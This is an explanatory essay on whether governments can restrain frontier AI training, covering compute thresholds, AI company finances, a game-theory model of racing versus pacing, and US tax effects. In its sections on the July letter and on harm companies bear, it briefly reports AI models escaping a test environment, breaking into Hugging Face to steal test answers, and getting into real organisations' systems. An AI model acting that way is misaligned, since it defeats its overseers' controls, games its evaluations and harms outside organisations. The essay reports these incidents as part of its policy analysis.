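# Do governments have different financial incentives from AI companies, and can they restrain frontier AI development?

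## The claim that governments can stop what companies cannot

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A handful of private companies do most of that work, as Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir note in *Policy 101*, a Harvard primer. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of these firms said development was moving too fast for safety and looked to governments for help. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in an essay, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

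Many people outside the companies share that hope, and much of it rests on a belief about money. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A company at the frontier profits from speed, since customers and investors follow the best model.
2. A government does not live on that profit.
3. A government is therefore freer than a company to restrict frontier AI.
4. So a government can restrict it.

Any of these can fail while the ones before it hold.

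### Who makes the argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, makes this claim most bluntly. It expects smarter-than-human AI to kill everyone unless the world stops building it. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that "the power to ban dangerous technology is already vested in governments." It argues that losing one research programme would matter a great deal to the AI industry but hardly at all to a state that already regulates an enormous number of things. A companion page, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, explains why MIRI doesn't expect company heads to stop AI development. It says that if Sam Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and its partner Microsoft might well replace him, and that if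 OpenAI did close, its rivals would carry on.

Advocates of public AI, meaning models that public bodies build or run under democratic oversight, reach a similar conclusion from a different concern. Pascal and Sanders (2025), in *Why US States Are the Best Labs for Public AI*, write that private developers' core incentive is to deliver returns to shareholders, and that a public developer would have different incentives. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the US government to turn the two labs into public agencies if investors abandon them. They write that instead of competing training runs that feed investor hype, "we could limit AI training resources based on cost and benefit to ..."

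MIRI researchers want the state to ban superintelligence for everyone, including itself, while Schneier and Sanders want the state to become an AI developer. A government with its own frontier laboratory would have staff, a budget and some prestige that depend on its next model, so it would not be as separate from the race as the argument assumes.

### What there is to restrict

A frontier training run is the long computation that produces a new top model. In the first stage, pretraining, computers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts enormous quantities of text well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss, the usual metric for this stage, as a measure of how well the model compresses the information in text. The next stage, reinforcement learning, uses trial and reward to teach the model to solve science problems,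 write code and behave as an assistant. Engineers measure the size of the whole run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

Rough arithmetic shows why training a frontier model takes large buildings. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 nearly 8,000 years. To finish in three months, a company needs around 32,000 of them working together and tens of megawatts of electricity. Newer chips reduce the number, but the run still needs a large building. A site like that has a grid connection, a building permit and a chip supplier with a record of the order.

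Few companies can afford a frontier training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the number capable of one at "only a few", each making one or two a year. This makes a public restriction technically conceivable, because an inspector would have only a short list of companies to question and places to visit.

How short depends on where the threshold is set. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods for international AI agreements, lists the thresholds in four proposals. Some proposals ban training above a certain size, while others require a licence or monitoring. The chip counts below use the same assumptions as before.

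| Size of run (operations) | H100 chips needed to finish in three months | What the four proposals do above this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | about 3 | one requires a licence or monitoring |
| 10²⁴ | about 320 | one prohibits training |
| 10²⁵ | about 3,200 | one prohibits training; two require a licence or monitoring |
| 10²⁷ | about 320,000 | two prohibit training |

The sites at the bottom of the table are too big to hide, while those at the top would fit under a desk. Current models fall awkwardly in between. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a note on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring big computing clusters. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to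 have used more. Even so, a ban at 10²⁷ operations would not have affected most of that year's Claude models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) had already warned that AI projects are easy to see only while they need many thousands of advanced chips.

### Disclosure, release and training

AI rules vary a good deal in how much they restrict developers, and treating them as one thing causes much confusion. Disclosure rules require a company to give the government information but don't limit what it may train. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* lists the typical duties, which are to give notice before a frontier training run, describe security arrangements, report large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and share safety test results.

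A release rule keeps an unsafe model off the market, but it does not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use, including to develop its next model. Amodei asked for a release rule in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), arguing that existing transparency laws were not enough and that models should face the kind of testing that cars, aircraft and drugs do. A model can matter a great deal before it is released. Anthropic revealed in November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards.

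A restriction on training, as the term is used from here on, is a binding public rule that limits, delays, licenses or forbids the training of more capable models. It can take several forms:

- A ceiling on operations, as in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.
- A wait. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop its successor.
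- A cap on the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. In the example that Dean and Larsen (2026) give in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent serves customers.
- A limit on measured capability. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit, and since loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a model could improve in that stage without moving the number.
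- A ban on a kind of system. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, rejects both of the options in its title and wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI itself.

Disclosure takes some of a developer's staff time and perhaps causes some embarrassment. A restriction on training affects the next model, which is what investors have paid for. So a government that passes disclosure laws has not yet shown that it would accept the losses from restricting training.

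### Where the argument can break

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. This explains why the companies have an incentive to move fast now, but that incentive may not last. Schneier and Sanders observe that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and they doubt that the labs will ever be sustainably profitable. If investors came to agree, they would stop funding the labs, and development would slow down without regulation.

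Regulation can also be profitable for AI companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the firms they govern. Sacks argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many makers of small custom models cannot. A rule could favor big labs in this way and still make the world safer.

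The claim that governments do not depend on AI profits is harder to judge, because "financial incentive" can mean at least three things for a government.

One of a government's incentives is fiscal, meaning what it gains or loses from an activity through taxes, fees, dividends and spending. It is uncertain whether AI will help or hurt public budgets. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that automation can shrink public revenue, because taxes on labour are its largest source and multinational AI companies are good at booking profits in low-tax countries. A finance ministry that believed this would have a reason to want AI to advance more slowly, or at least to be taxed differently.

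Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposes a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, so that the government could use its votes to steer them. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Schneier reply in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that a government with such a holding would have reason to remove regulations that hinder the companies. That article appeared in June, and in August the same two writers called for nationalisation. The two positions are mostly consistent, because their trust in government depends on its having no stake in share prices. The June article is about shares in companies that still pursue a rising valuation, while the August one is about public agencies with no share price to protect.

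Voters and markets also judge a government on the wider economy, whatever the state of its own accounts. Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5 per cent of US GDP in 2027, and infers that any commercially damaging decision by the leading labs would probably affect the whole economy. Very little of that spending reaches the Treasury as revenue, but a government that collected almost nothing from AI could still fear the slump that might follow a restriction. Political economists call this structural pressure. A government has a reason not to restrict an industry if it expects to lose investment, jobs or market value as a result, even when nobody lobbies.

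The last meaning covers officials' own investments, donors and chances at the next election. These interests can differ from the state's. A rule that would save the public money may cost a minister a campaign contribution. Pascal and Sanders are enthusiastic about public AI, but they wrote in 2025 that they had "no faith" in the federal version, and blamed self-dealing and incompetence in the Trump administration. They placed their hopes in the US states instead.

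*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) states the doubters' case plainly. It describes government as regulating companies that it also depends on for its operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. None of the three meanings quite covers dependence for operations. An agency that relies on a company's models is a customer with a lot to lose if the company gets into trouble.

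Even a government with no financial incentive to race would still need a reason to stop. Donald Trump's stated objection to tighter rules, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*, is that they could give China an edge, and that objection would remain even if AI companies paid no tax. Inattention is another obstacle. MIRI's *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* reports that people in the industry tell MIRI regulation will fix the problem, while policymakers in Washington assume the companies have it under control. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal in September 2026. Eleven weeks is a short time for a legislature, but the industry was asking for limits, and the government's response in that time was a voluntary accord.

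A government that is free to stop AI development may still lack the means to do so. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, distinguish a halt to AI development from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery needed to order a halt and carry it out. They list as an open research question whether a US president who wanted to stop AI development tomorrow could do so, and under which legal powers. This is in slight tension with their colleagues' claim that governments already have the power to ban it. They can both be right, because a legislature can pass a ban whenever it likes, but the means of detecting and stopping violations are still largely unbuilt.

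Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related distinction between the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Different parties hold these, and no structure connects them. A party that has the authority to stop something also may not use it. Their example is FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns about the bank for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

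A government might also restrict the wrong thing. AI progress depends on data and algorithms as well as computing power, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if governments control only computing power, the other two will keep improving models. The paper therefore considers how to police research itself, which is much harder to observe than a data centre.

### Imposing a restriction and sustaining it

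A government's success in passing a restriction on training is a rather poor predictor of whether the rule will stay in force as its cost grows and governments change. Barnett and Scher plan separately for a short-term pause of months to years, which the United States might begin alone if its lead were large enough, and a subsequent long-term moratorium, for which the infrastructure would not be ready at the start. They doubt that a purely American halt would be stable for long, since other countries would catch up.

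A limit on AI becomes more burdensome over time, partly because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. A government that wants to cap capability therefore has to keep lowering its threshold. Lowering it from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ operations extends the rule from sites with hundreds of thousands of chips to sites with a few hundred, and each reduction brings in universities and ordinary companies that had no objection to the original law. The limit also means giving up more benefits as AI improves. Barnett and Scher concede that the technologies banned in the past mostly had little to offer in the short run, while AI will probably bring large economic and military gains well before the point where they think development must stop.

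Political support for a restriction tends to fade over time. A frightening incident can produce a majority for one within weeks. If the restriction then works, by its sixth year voters will have seen no disaster, only the growth that other countries have had in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with voluntary publication and contracts, but they say of the later stage that "a law is how it lasts." In the United States, even a law may not last. Pascal and Sanders complain of federal "policy whiplash every two years", and a training threshold that needs regular lowering would come up for decision about as often as House elections are held.

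## Why AI companies do not slow down on their own

The case for government control starts from the claim that frontier AI companies profit from speed. This became easier to check in October 2026, when Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures reach the public through press leaks, so they are less certain.

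### Contracts, investors, staff and customers

A frontier company has to reserve computing power years before it knows how much it will sell. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* estimates that Anthropic agreed to $517 billion of such deals in the eleven months to August 2026. It reportedly agreed to pay Google $200 billion over five years and Amazon $100 billion over a decade, according to Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found seven contracts worth $630 billion in the company's prospectus. Anthropic must pay 70 per cent of that, about $441 billion, even if it never uses the computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total nearer $800 billion.

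Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $16.8 billion. At that rate, $441 billion is about six and a half years of sales.

The contracts still leave room for a short pause. The same chips can train a model or run one for customers, which is why Dean and Larsen could propose moving them from one job to the other. If the Google and Amazon payments are spread evenly over the years, they come to about $50 billion a year, or $12 billion for a 90-day pause. Anthropic could afford that, since it would still be selling its existing models and, Tully reports, had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it went public. The contracts are a bigger obstacle to a pause of several years, because Anthropic presumably signed them expecting far higher sales, and those have to come from better models.

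Anthropic's finances are healthier than its net loss makes them look. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting charge for the rise in value of notes Anthropic had issued that convert into shares. Its ordinary business lost $693 million, on revenue about 13.5 times that of a year earlier, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. In all of 2025, its ordinary business lost more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

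OpenAI has less room to slow down. It took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). It now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and its quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). At the end of November its annualized sales were about $50 billion, no higher than two months earlier, and the quarter was nearly 20 per cent below the company's own projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Radar Digital, a digital marketing site, puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030 (*OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026*, 2026). A company in this position has to keep raising money from investors,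 which makes it hard to tell them that its next model will be late.

Investors have paid for years of rapid growth that has yet to happen. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private funding round in May. In November it offered 980 million shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Arab News, *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), or some 22 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The shares closed 17 per cent higher on their first day, even though US stock indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Because the share price depends on rapid growth, it would probably fall well before sales did if Anthropic announced that its next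 model would come a year late while its rivals kept to their schedules.

If Anthropic's founders slowed down, its shareholders could not easily force them to speed up again. Nolan describes a special class of shares that keeps power with the seven cofounders. So MIRI's prediction that OpenAI's partners would replace a chief executive who tried to shut the company down fits Anthropic less well. The founders could slow down and keep their jobs, but they would find it harder to raise money.

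*Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI has put off its own listing, probably until 2027. A company has a particular reason to have a strong model in the year before it hopes to sell shares.

Frontier companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares. Anthropic employees could sell 10 per cent of theirs on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), so the value of most of their holdings still depended on the company's prospects. A slowdown would cost many of them a lot of money. But staff can also push for a slowdown. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many employees joined for its safety mission, and that some may leave if they feel the company is not living up to it.

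It is harder to establish how readily customers switch to the best model. The closest thing to evidence comes from Mowshowitz, who links a slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth, from about 150 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 per cent in the third, to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. He also mentions a claimed seasonal dip and complaints about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data. Anthropic is unlikely to be losing many customers if its revenue grew by 45 per cent in three months, so this is weak evidence for switching and better evidence that new business goes to the company with the best model. Switching could still hurt Anthropic, because its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

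As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors. The company says in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Many of Anthropic's own staff want to slow this development more than any other.

### The July letter and the September call

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which later reached 1,386 signatures. *Pacing* means holding development to the speed at which safety work advances. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress",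 and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. They had recently seen why they might need that option, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Experts told Nolan that no lab could credibly slow down alone, and that the labs wanted someone neutral to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

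Amodei went further in September, writing that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves frontier capabilities. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, that Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right," and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but people still had to work out the details. Amodei's one immediate commitment was to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei left the slowdown itself to legislation, which he outlined in November. Anthropic took the same position in its prospectus. In Mowshowitz's summary, the company would host the evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

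Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened their earlier safety commitments. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A new version in February 2026 dropped the promise to pause even if its rivals continued. Since April 2025, OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

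OpenAI still pledges to pause development if a model reaches "critical", the highest risk tier in its policy, until it has better controls. Several outside safety experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face break-in may have met that threshold, but OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did. The company deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, and said that no model due for release was involved. Such a pledge is weak because the company that would lose money by pausing also decides whether it has to pause.

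### A model of racing and pacing

All of this fits the companies' own explanation, that each would slow down if the others did. It would also fit the explanation that they simply prefer to race and find it convenient to blame one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), economists at MIT and Columbia, give a way to tell these explanations apart. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

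The model has two firms, each of which chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability, A, is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which covers both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is level with safety or below it. Once that firm goes above safety, both firms face a hazard rate, λ, the chance per year that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Even if both firms then pause, the danger lasts until safety catches up with the more capable firm.

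Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aⱼ is its rival's capability. A little more capability of its own raises the firm's profit in proportion to α, and a little more of its rival's lowers it in proportion to β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace, they advance at speed g and their profits grow at g(α − β) a year, while the firms discount future profits at a rate r. For each dollar of current yearly profit, everything they will ever earn is then worth

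value of pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the firms collect them only while no disaster has occurred. A hazard that cuts off future profits works just like a higher discount rate, so with a constant hazard

value of racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Both firms prefer pacing when the hazard, λ, is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth in profit that they give up by going slowly. In the full model, the hazard may rise as capability gets further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh then replace λ in this condition with an effective hazard, λ_eff, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the changing hazard does.

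As an illustration, let r be 0.10 and α − β be 0.06, and let safety advance at half of full speed, so that g is 0.5. Pacing is then worth 1/0.07, or 14.3 years of current profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.04 + λ), so the threshold at which the two are equal is a hazard λ of 0.03, or 3 per cent a year. The last column of the table also needs a value for α by itself, here 0.12, which makes β 0.06.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of racing, in years of current profit | Value of pacing | Outcome |
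|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 20.0 | 14.3 | both prefer to race |
| 3% | 26% | 14.3 | 14.3 | neither option is better |
| 5% | 39% | 11.1 | 14.3 | both prefer to pace, but may race |
| 7% | 50% | 9.1 | 14.3 | constant racing is no longer stable |

The firms in this example would accept a one-in-five chance of disaster within a decade. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. A 10 per cent risk over ten years is about 1 per cent a year. Two firms with the numbers in this example that cared only about profit could believe Hubinger's estimate and still race.

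Nobody has measured α, β or g for real companies, so the 3 per cent threshold should not be taken literally, but the direction in which it moves is more informative. If safety advanced at a tenth of full speed instead of half, the threshold would rise to 5.4 per cent, so slow safety research makes firms less willing to wait for it. The discount rate does not affect the threshold when the hazard is constant. It does matter when the hazard grows with distance, because the worst years come last and an impatient firm gives them little weight. A company that has to raise money every year is likely to behave like an impatient firm.

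At a hazard of 5 per cent, pacing is worth over a quarter more to each firm than racing if both do it, but they may still race. If the firms are level and only one slows down, the other still sets the frontier, so the danger stays the same and the slower firm falls behind.

A firm with a lead can hold itself to the speed of safety until its rival catches up, and both firms are safe during that time. Each year of this spares the leader a hazard of λ but leaves it with 1 − g less capability than racing would, which lowers its later profits in proportion to (1 − g)α. Against a rival that will race whatever happens, slowing down is more profitable than racing only when λ is above (1 − g)α, which is 6 per cent with the numbers here. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing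 immediately. That gap of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going.

Between 3 and 6 per cent, pacing and racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, so each does what it expects the other to do. The width of this range is (1 − g)β, so it depends on how much a rival's progress harms a firm. Firms that compete for the same customers can therefore get stuck racing at levels of danger where firms in separate markets would pace.

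When they start also matters. At 5 per cent, two evenly matched firms that had already moved ahead of safety would both pause if safety could catch up within about three and a half years, but would race and accept the danger if it needed longer. This is worrying given Hubinger's other statement that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

The argument so far assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. Real companies keep their newest models to themselves for a while, and Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and deploying it where the rival can see it. During the lag, one firm can race unnoticed while its rival keeps pacing. The rival starts racing when it finds out, but the first firm keeps its lead. A longer lag allows a bigger lead, so the threat of retaliation does less to deter racing.

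Pacing can survive more secrecy when the hazard is higher. With the same numbers, a lag of six months breaks it at a hazard of 3.1 per cent a year, while at 5 per cent it would take a lag of 14 years. Secrecy therefore does most harm when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. The evaluators whom Amodei and Altman promised to admit could make a real difference then, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest much the same, since an outsider who can see internal models shortens the lag. Below 3 per cent, openness makes no difference because the firms would rather race.

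The model leaves out that there are more than two frontier companies, that they disagree about the hazard, and that they can raise g by spending money on safety research. It also omits the billions it costs to build a better AI system, which should make slowing down a little more attractive than the formulas suggest.

### Harm that companies do not count

When the hazard is between 3 and 6 per cent, the firms have a coordination problem. Each would willingly slow down if it could be sure the other would too, so an agreement with inspections would be enough. A government would be useful mainly for checking that both firms comply, and they would have reason to welcome it.

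Below 3 per cent, AI companies would choose to race even if they could sign any agreement they liked, because they lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh state this assumption explicitly, and note that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they took losses to the rest of society into account.

Suppose that, in the same example, a disaster also does harm to other people worth 100 times the firms' combined yearly profit at the time. Someone who counted that harm along with the profits would want the firms to slow down once the hazard reached about 0.4 per cent a year, while the firms themselves would want to do so only at 3 per cent. At Hubinger's figure of 1 per cent, any agreement among the companies would therefore be to keep racing.

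The public also gets benefits from AI that never appear as profit, and these must be weighed against the harm. If AI were worth ten times as much to the public as it earns for the companies, the harm would have to be ten times larger for the threshold to stay the same.

The July letter and Amodei's September essay both describe the coordination problem, but that doesn't prove it is the only problem. A company can sincerely want help holding its rivals to a common pace and still oppose a limit that would cost it money even if every rival obeyed. Critics suspect that companies asking for such help want protection from smaller competitors.

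AI companies do bear some of the cost of the harm they cause or risk. The best argument in their favour is Fudenberg and Koh's result that when the hazard is high enough, racing against a rival who always races is unprofitable, which gives firms a selfish reason to slow down. Smaller problems also cost them money. The US government restricted several frontier models in the summer of 2026, and Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks, while OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic reviewed roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure and found four incidents in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. It then had to tell prospective shareholders about them. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers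 it later found to be breaking its usage policies, which gives some idea of what enforcing those policies could cost.

None of these losses has yet been large enough to slow a company down. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 per cent in the quarter after the suspension began. The $1.5 billion it agreed to pay in 2025 to settle authors' claims over pirated books was little more than 1 per cent of the cash it held a year later. Lawsuits also cannot recover more than a company has. Anthropic's shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so a disaster that did $10 trillion of damage would cost them about as much as one that did $2 trillion.

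## What a national budget gains and loses from frontier AI

A disaster caused by AI would do most of its damage to people who own no shares in the company responsible. A national treasury taxes those people, so it would lose revenue in a disaster, just as it gains revenue when AI raises their incomes. A government's fiscal incentive to restrict training depends on how those losses compare with those gains. The United States is the obvious case to examine because most frontier developers are there.

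The US federal government took in $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 and spent $7.40 trillion, according to Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). Roughly 85 per cent of the revenue comes from taxing people and their work, according to IPS Journal. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) gives a similar figure for 2025, when individual income and payroll taxes supplied 84 per cent of revenue. The income tax also covers dividends and capital gains, so taxes on wages alone supplied somewhat less. Corporate income tax from all industries combined supplied under 9 per cent.

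### Tax from the AI companies and their owners

Companies that lose money owe little or no corporate income tax, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been losing money. For some years after they become profitable, they can use past losses to offset most of their profit.

The large companies that sell computing power to AI developers are very profitable but pay little tax for their size. Gardner (2026), in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, found that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla reported $315 billion of US profits for 2025 and paid about $15 billion, or 4.9 per cent, in federal income tax. At the full rate of 21 per cent, they would have paid $66 billion. ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) ranks Microsoft first, with $18.7 billion of tax breaks.

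Gardner thinks much of this probably comes from the tax law of July 2025, which lets a company deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year it buys it. A profitable company that spends $10 billion on chips can take $2.1 billion off that year's tax bill. It can't deduct those chips again in later years, so the Treasury eventually gets the money, but new deductions keep arriving as long as spending on data centres keeps rising. Corporate tax receipts fell by 24 per cent in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 while total receipts rose, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). AI is only part of the reason, because the law cut taxes for other industries too. A restriction on training that discouraged new data centres could raise corporate tax receipts for a few years if the companies' other businesses stayed profitable.

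Staff pay income tax on their shares when they receive them, and every $10 billion of shares brings the Treasury around $4 billion. Investors pay a much lower rate on their gains. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes an effective capital gains rate of 9 per cent, because owners pay nothing until they sell, and their heirs never pay tax on gains made before the owner's death. If Anthropic's whole value of $1.5 trillion were a gain belonging to American taxpayers, tax at that rate would raise $135 billion over many years, which is less than the federal government borrowed in an average month of fiscal 2026.

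People who look to governments for restraint are right that the US Treasury does not depend on AI companies' profits. The wider economy matters much more to the Treasury.

### Tax on wider growth

US budget forecasters expect modest gains from AI. Dynan and colleagues report that the Congressional Budget Office assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the coming decade. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that AI would make the economy 1.5 per cent larger by 2035 and reduce federal deficits by about $400 billion over ten years. By comparison, the Congressional Budget Office's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* puts the projected total deficit for 2027 to 2036 at $24.4 trillion.

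Dynan and colleagues, including Elmendorf, a former head of the budget office, ask what would happen if AI did much more than that. They apply the budget office's methods to four scenarios over 30 years. In the mildest, AI adds another half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and everyone's income rises in proportion. The economy would be 5 per cent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and 16 per cent larger after thirty. Federal debt, which the budget office expects to reach 175 per cent of GDP by then, would be 39 percentage points lower.

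Taxes account for only 2 of the 39 points of this improvement, because revenue grows only slightly faster than the economy. Slower growth in spending accounts for 30. State pensions, for example, rise with prices rather than wages once people have retired, so faster economic growth makes them smaller relative to the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let this happen, since most kinds of spending have kept pace with GDP for decades. If Congress raised pensions and programmes in line with GDP, much of the gain would disappear.

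Faster growth also tends to raise interest rates, which is expensive for a government with this much debt. The budget office expects rates to rise about as much as productivity growth does. On the $56 trillion of debt it projects for 2036, an extra half a percentage point would cost $280 billion a year once the government had refinanced all of it. An economy 5 per cent larger would bring in about $415 billion a year in extra revenue.

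None of these estimates measures the cost of restricting training. Companies have barely begun to use existing models and would keep adopting them under a limit on new ones. A treasury would give up only the additional growth from stronger models, which may be most of the total or very little of it. Dynan and colleagues leave regulation out. The Congressional Budget Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* says it is uncertain whether AI will raise or lower revenue and spending.

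### Wages that turn into profits

The greatest danger to revenue is that AI takes over work whose wages are now taxed. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe two stages. In the first, AI does much of the paid work but people still consume what it produces, so they would shift taxes from wages to consumption. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption, which a consumption tax misses. The government would then have to tax AI capital directly, which they compare to harvesting because taking too much now leaves less to take later. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 per cent of the capital a year.

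They show that the most a government can raise from wages, as a share of the economy, shrinks towards zero as capital's share of income approaches one. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce the formula, which can be written as

largest possible wage-tax revenue ÷ GDP = s / (1 + εs)

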